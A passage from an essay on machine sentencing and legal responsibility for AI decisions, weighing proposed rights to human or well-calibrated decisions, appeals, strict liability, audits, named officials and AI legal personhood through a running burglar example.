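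But these laws protect different things, as Shany acknowledges. Some forbid certain decisions, some let people opt out, and some only provide an appeal. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention protects people from significant automated decisions made without considering their views. Someone might argue that a language model meets this requirement if it lets the burglar's lawyer comment on its draft sentence and replies to her. The burglar would then get a hearing of sorts, though no human would decide his sentence.

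Shany's argument is also more about how international law develops than about what people are owed. He explains in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023) that his criteria are mostly descriptive, because they come from how lawmakers have justified new human rights. Many governments could adopt a right for poor reasons. The objection to machine judges could supply a moral basis for the right, but it establishes only that something is lost when a machine decides, and a human right needs a stronger premise.

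A universal right to a human decision would also have to cover the tenant who faces a six-year wait to recover her deposit. A court could offer her a machine's decision next week if she may waive the right, but otherwise the right could keep her from getting that decision even if she wants it. Shany's account allows states to limit the right, but if they could do so whenever courts were busy, the right would give the burglar little protection.

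### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He does so despite discussing a case he calls plainly troubling, which he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

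Huq thinks we should judge a system by its mistakes across everyone it affects, not by one person's case. A human reviewer may overturn Taylor's wrongful refusal but also approve people whom the machine had correctly refused, giving them help that could have gone to someone who qualified. Sentencing provides some evidence. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

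He also argues that human review often addresses the wrong problem. If the law limits the relevant facts to a fixed list, a new fact can't change the answer. If the system has overlooked something relevant, its designers should add it for everybody instead of leaving each person to point it out. A correction made only for the burglar whose interpreter had shortened his apology wouldn't help the next person this happened to.

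A system counts as well calibrated only if it avoids flawed training data and meets the usual professional standards. Huq thinks the right should also take account of due process, privacy and equality. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues that mandatory audits or an ombudsman would enforce the right better than individual lawsuits. An auditor can compare thousands of cases and help people who never complain.

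The article's main example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of those labels, or roughly 34,000, were wrong. Officials who worked with the system also made false accusations about 44 per cent of the time. Huq points out that this is hardly better than tossing a coin, but on the same number of claims it would have meant about 17,700 false accusations, or 16,500 fewer. His warning that reviewers add mistakes applies best to systems that already work well, and people judged by a bad system need help before auditors examine it.

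*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) suggests another right that doesn't depend on a human decision-maker. It would require whoever applies a rule drawn from data to consider whether the rule fits the particular person, given how individualised it is, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would do. The standard would be high in the burglar's case, because he may go to prison for months on the basis of a pattern in other people's cases. A system might meet it by taking into account that his short apology went through an interpreter. He would then get a more suitable sentence, though still not one that a person had chosen.

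Huq's proposal doesn't meet the objection either, because good calibration doesn't give the burglar anyone who can answer for his sentence. Huq doubts that people have an interest in taking part in decisions apart from their interest in the results. But he would keep machines away from decisions that involve moral judgement, at least for the foreseeable future, so he and Tasioulas could both want a judge to sentence the burglar. Only Huq's reason would disappear if machines became good enough at moral judgement.

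The two rights are compatible. A court could have auditors check its software and still require a judge to choose each sentence. They compete mainly for officials' time, since an official who spends an hour on one appeal can't use it to look for a fault that affects hundreds of people.

### Whether an appeal is enough

A right of appeal seems to let people have a machine's quick decision and still go to a human if they are unhappy with it. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal to use software in the lower courts and have human judges hear the appeals. Experienced judges would continue to develop the law, but only through the cases that reached them, so people with the money and confidence to appeal would have most of the influence on it.

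An appeal limited to correcting errors would not change the burglar's 18-month sentence, because the sentence is lawful. If he can ask a judge to sentence him again without having to show an error, the machine's sentence is more like an offer he can refuse. Drivers caught by a speed camera often have a similar choice between paying a fixed penalty and going to court. Few of them feel they have been denied a judge, because the penalty is small and implies little about their character.

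A prison sentence is different, partly because the burglar may already be serving it. If his appeal takes four months, he will have spent them in a cell on a machine's decision, and the judge can't give them back even if she agrees that 18 months is right. The court could suspend the sentence until she has heard him. She should also reach her own figure before she sees the machine's, because people often review an algorithm's output badly (Solove and Matsumi 2024).

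With these protections, an appeal answers the objection for the burglars who use it. For the others, the value of the right depends on why they don't appeal. A man who understands the choice, has a lawyer and wants to get the matter over with has given up an appeal he could have had. But the right has little practical value for a man who doesn't understand the notice, has no lawyer or fears that the judge will increase his sentence.

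The people who most need an appeal may be the least likely to make one. Suppose again that 50 of the machine's 5,000 sentences a year are seriously wrong. If a tenth of burglars appeal, and those with wrong sentences are no more likely to do so, judges will see about 5 of the 50. Even if half of the 50 appeal, judges will miss the other 25. Men who needed an interpreter in court will probably be over-represented among those 25, because they are less likely to notice what went wrong. Huq makes a similar point about exam grades, where an appeals system tends to help the families who are best at using it.

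*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) observes that many official decisions are not routinely reviewed. People therefore have to trust the decision-makers to have absorbed principles such as fairness and respect for the law, and must be able to question decisions they distrust. If a machine sentences a burglar and he does not appeal, nobody will have considered what he deserves, whereas a judge would have done so before sentencing him.

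The court could make review automatic, as many American states do with death sentences, but a judge who properly reconsidered every burglar's sentence would save little time. The court could instead reverse the default, so that a judge sentences every burglar except those who choose the machine after speaking to a lawyer. A man who couldn't read the form, or who didn't trust it and left it blank, would then go before a judge.

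## Assigning responsibility to people, to firms or to the machine in law

A ministry that can't find enough judges might keep version (c), in which the machine sentences the burglar, and look for someone else to answer for the sentence. Lawyers and philosophers have suggested the software company, a named official, a volunteer, the engineers and even the machine. The table shows what each arrangement could give the burglar if it worked as its supporters intend. "Personal answerability" means that a human answers to the burglar for the sentence he received.

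| Remedy | Compensation | Sanction | Reasons | Personal answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with insurance | Yes, for the harms it covers | No, only a cost | Only what a court makes the firm disclose | No |
| Audits and decision records | No, but they help to prove a claim | No, but they provide evidence | What caused the sentence | No |
| Named official | No | Yes | Why the ministry runs the system as it does | Only for a class of sentences |
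| Accepting blame in advance | No | Yes | No | In form only |
| Volunteering to answer | No | No | Yes, if the volunteer can find them | A duty to answer, without having decided |
| Moral entanglement | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | For the harm, not the decision |
| Systems designed for answerability | No | No | Yes | Depends on who replies |
| Legal personality for the machine | If it has money | A fine or a shutdown | No | No |

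### Strict liability and insurance

Someone who sues for an injury ordinarily has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability for products, she only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her.

In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, describes a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers tested it thoroughly, and nobody can discover whether it mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that stopping him from making a mess would keep the house cleaner. The makers would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because negligence law counts even very small risks as foreseeable. But if they took every reasonable precaution, they weren't careless, and the family may get no compensation. Strict liability would help the family, since a robot that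 injures infants isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money for compensation. If, as before, 50 of the machine's 5,000 sentences a year are seriously wrong, and each of those men is owed £10,000 for his extra months in prison, the total is £500,000, which an insurer could cover for a little over £100 per sentence. The company would have some reason to correct faults, because its premium would fall. But if a correction cost more than it saved, the company could treat the extra months in prison as a running cost, which is intolerable even though the same attitude towards dented cars is acceptable.

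European law has moved only partway towards this model. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's milder proposal of September 2022 would still have required victims to show fault, but it would have let courts presume that the fault caused the harm and order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*). Victims who allege carelessness therefore generally depend on their own country's law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

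The part that survived is the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Only Hungary had written the directive into national law by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported five days before the deadline for doing so that Ireland had not published a draft.

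Under the directive, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. Learning machines may well have such defects, as Matthias warned, so the defence could leave victims without compensation in the kind of case that strict liability seemed to solve.

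The directive also covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover four extra months in prison, though the burglar might have a claim if they caused a medically recognised depression. It also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves, so Harry would need some other law if hiring software discriminated against him, and so would a woman who received a false debt.

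English law is also changing slowly. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on accidental harms drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement's main conclusion is that existing law is generally adequate, because AI systems can't be liable themselves and courts can therefore allocate responsibility among people and companies. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, proposes extending strict liability to software and AI while keeping the existing defences. The final report is due in late 2027.

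### Audits and decision records

Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, describes a shift in European policy from compensating people after harm to making companies prevent it. As part of this shift, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log what they do, and organisations that use them to keep the logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. A court that kept the logs for only six months could delete the record of the burglar's sentence a year before the sentence ended.

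To be useful, the record would have to contain the file exactly as the machine received it, the version of the model and the ministry's instructions. An engineer could then test whether the defendant's short apology, given through an interpreter, had added four months to his sentence. The court's record might not be enough, because one company may have collected the training data, another built the model and a third adapted it for sentencing. If the fault began with the first company, the court's log would show how the system treated the apology but not where it learned to do so.

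Tasioulas calls the ability to find the causes of a system's behaviour "traceability", and thinks that without it, building or using a system that could threaten people's interests is hard to justify. I agree that a court shouldn't use a sentencing system whose results nobody can investigate. But a perfect record might show that the short apology added four months to the burglar's sentence and that nobody decided it should. He would then have strong evidence for an appeal, but the auditor could tell him nothing more.

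### A named official for each class of decision

Records are more useful if somebody has to act on them. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors and learns that false statements persuade more of them to invest. No employee reads the messages. To convict the company of the relevant crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that it knew the statements were false or unreasonably took a risk it was aware of, and might be unable to prove either. If the law had made a particular executive responsible for checking the messages, she could be at fault for failing to check them, even if she didn't know that any statements were false.

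British financial regulation already works roughly like this. Banks must name a senior manager for each important part of the business, and a regulator can penalise her if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A justice ministry could similarly name an official responsible for burglary sentences. She would have to explain publicly how the system treats previous convictions and show that it works for defendants who use interpreters, without assuming that somebody else had tested it.

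The requirement of reasonable steps protects her from punishment for things she couldn't control. An Italian case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what can happen without it. A court convicted three Google executives over a video of an assault on a disabled person, which students had uploaded. Google removed the video two months after the upload, when the police asked it to. Critics said that no company could realistically approve every upload. An appeal court later acquitted the executives. If the executives could have set up a better way to remove such videos, it would be fair to ask why they hadn't, but that question is about the company's system rather than this one video.

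A ministry could bring its official closer to individual cases by making the classes of cases narrower. Instead of justifying sentences for burglary in general, she might have to justify them for burglaries of occupied homes by remorseful men with two previous convictions. If the classes were narrow enough and she chose the sentence for each, a person would have chosen 18 months for men like the burglar, as legislators do when they set a mandatory sentence. But the ministry would then hardly need a learning system, since a clerk could look up the sentence.

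### Volunteering to take responsibility

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a bolder version of the named-official approach in reply to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. They think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does, even if only that agreement connected her to its actions. They call this a "blank check". A general would accept blame and punishment for events she can't predict, in exchange for the prestige of her position.

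This has some advantages. The general couldn't complain that the punishment was a surprise, and she would have a strong reason to insist on thorough tests. If no general would sign, the army would learn something about how far its officers trusted the weapon.

It is much less clear that the general can become blameworthy by volunteering. Suppose a man's brother breaks a neighbour's window and the man says, "Blame me." The neighbour can send him the bill, but it would be strange for her to resent him, since he didn't break the window. If the general signed recklessly, she is to blame for that whether or not she volunteered, like anyone else who recklessly deploys a dangerous weapon. If she signed after careful tests, her consent may make a penalty less unfair to her, but it doesn't make her guilty of the killing. A dead soldier's brother who watched her go to prison might reasonably feel that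 the court had punished her because she was available, even though she hadn't done the killing.

Maximilian Kiener rejects the blank check but thinks people can take responsibility at will in another sense. On his view, a person can make herself *answerable* for harm from an AI system by saying that she will answer for it, much as she can permit something by consenting to it. She can do this before or after the harm occurs.

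Kiener's version is easier to accept because people often create obligations by speaking. If you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, you are then obliged to help her, but a promise can't make it true that you helped her last Saturday. An official can likewise give herself a duty to find out why the burglar got 22 months and explain it to him, but she can't make it true that she chose 22 months or had reasons for it.

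The burglar would gain something from her offer, particularly if everyone else blamed the software company. But he would depend on someone being willing to make it. The ministry could solve this by making the duty part of a job, though it would then be more like the named official's duty than a free offer.

### Moral entanglement

Trystan Goetze, whose bank adviser example appeared earlier, thinks the people who make autonomous systems don't have this choice. He argues that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for the harm their systems cause, even when they aren't to blame for it. He calls them "morally entangled" with those systems.

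A well-known case from Bernard Williams makes the idea easier to accept. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would try to persuade him that he wasn't to blame, but they would be disturbed if he agreed straight away and felt no worse than a passer-by who saw the accident. He may owe the parents something that the passer-by doesn't, perhaps a visit or an honest account of what happened.

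An engineer who learns that her system gave the burglar four extra months is in some ways like the driver. If she tells his lawyer that the method was sound and goes back to work, she hasn't responded as she should, even if she's right. She ought to help find and correct the fault, and perhaps say sorry to him. This seems to describe what victims want from blameless people better than Champagne and Tonkens's account does, because it doesn't require anyone to pretend that the engineer did wrong.

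It is harder to say how much each person owes. The driver was alone in his cab, but several hundred people may have worked on the sentencing system, some of them on parts that don't affect sentences, such as the login screen. An apology from each of them wouldn't help the burglar much. The company could choose one person to respond for all of them, but that person might be a press officer who had never worked on the system.

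Goetze's account is also about harm. If the machine lawfully sentences the burglar to 18 months, its makers have no accident to respond to. They may be entangled with his sentence in some sense, but he isn't asking them to make amends.

### Systems designed for answerability

Shannon Vallor and her colleagues at the University of Edinburgh ask how an organisation could be built so that its people can answer. Vallor and the philosopher Tillmann Vierkant point out that people also often lack control over what they do and knowledge of why they do it. We hold one another responsible anyway, partly because being asked to answer makes people more responsible over time. On this view, the burglar can usefully demand an answer from an official even if she didn't foresee his 22 months.

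Vallor's team interviewed people in health, finance and government, and outlined a prototype of software that would help people in an organisation answer the people its systems affect. If a court used such software, the burglar could write to ask why nobody considered his disabled mother. The software would check whether she was mentioned in his file, identify the official who decided how the system should treat dependants, and send that official the question with a deadline. The official would reply to the burglar, and if she found a fault, the correction would go to the engineers.

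This could improve on the treatment Robodebt's victims received. It would also provide some of the exchange Tasioulas values, because a person would have to read what the burglar said and reply to it. But the software might write the reply too. A busy official could approve a page of sympathetic prose about the burglar's mother in ten seconds, and the burglar would be no better off than a man whose judge signs whatever sentence appears on her screen. A court would have to check how often officials changed the drafts and whether their replies ever led to a different sentence.

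### Making the machine a legal person

The remaining proposal is to make the machine liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". A robot wouldn't need a mind to have this status. Companies are legal persons, and the law could give a machine fewer rights and duties than a company has.

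Tasioulas compares the proposal to the deodand, an old rule of English law. If an animal or object caused harm, the owner could lose it even if he had done nothing wrong, and its value could go to the victims. The rule applied to early trains. Parliament abolished it in the nineteenth century, and no-fault liability and insurance eventually replaced it, compensating victims without treating the train as the culprit.

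Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant object that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. They also ask how a machine would pay. Suppose the software company makes its sentencing system a legal person and gives it a bank account with £10,000. If 50 men each have a claim for £10,000, the account can pay only one of them, and the company owes the other 49 nothing. Tasioulas mentions the possibility that a successful claimant, such as the burglar, might receive the machine itself or a share in it.

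A legislature could require the machine to carry insurance. The men would then get their money, but they would also have got it if the company had carried the insurance, so legal personality doesn't seem to add anything. Tasioulas doesn't consider the objections conclusive, and thinks limited forms of legal personality might suit some machines. That seems possible for a trading program that needs to hold money and make contracts, but legal personality would do little for a man in prison.

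The Law Commission raised the idea of legal personhood for AI again in 2025 without recommending it. According to Legal Futures, the reasons it gave in favour included filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. That separation, which the Commission presents as a benefit, is Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's main objection. The Commission also said there would have to be some way to punish an AI system that committed a crime. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that current systems "may not be sufficiently advanced to warrant this reform option", but that the pace of development makes the question worth discussing now.

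Several American states, by contrast, have denied AI legal personhood or are considering bills to do so. Idaho denied it in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit legal personhood, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also bar them from being spouses. Lawmakers worry that companies could use AI personhood to evade responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

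The Regulatory Review's article calls these laws premature and too categorical because they permanently close the question while research on AI cognition continues. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own statute. But the bills do combine two largely separate questions, whether a machine is conscious and whether it is a legal person. A company is a legal person although nobody thinks it is sentient. A state that wants to stop companies from shifting responsibility to their machines can therefore deny the machines legal personhood without declaring anything about consciousness. It would still have to decide who pays when a machine does harm.

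### Two remedies for the burglar

Suppose the ministry keeps version (c) and adopts two of these remedies. A compulsory insurance scheme compensates anyone who spends too long in prison because of the machine's mistake, and a named official agrees to answer every burglar who writes to her.

If the machine gives the burglar 22 months because it counted another man's conviction, and nobody notices until he is free, the scheme pays him £10,000. The official finds out what happened, apologises and has the fault corrected. This may well be more than he would get if a judge had made the same mistake, since he generally couldn't sue her. But he never had the chance, before he was sentenced, to tell a judge that the conviction wasn't his and have her look into it.

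Now suppose that the machine gives him 18 months and has made no mistake, so the scheme owes him nothing. He asks why he didn't get 14 months, and the official tells him how much his record added to the sentence and how much his remorse took off. She then reads his file and finds that she would have chosen 15. Like the justice minister, she can defend the machine but not the 18 months, unless she has the power to change his sentence, which would make her his judge. Either way, he went to prison before anyone had considered what he deserved.
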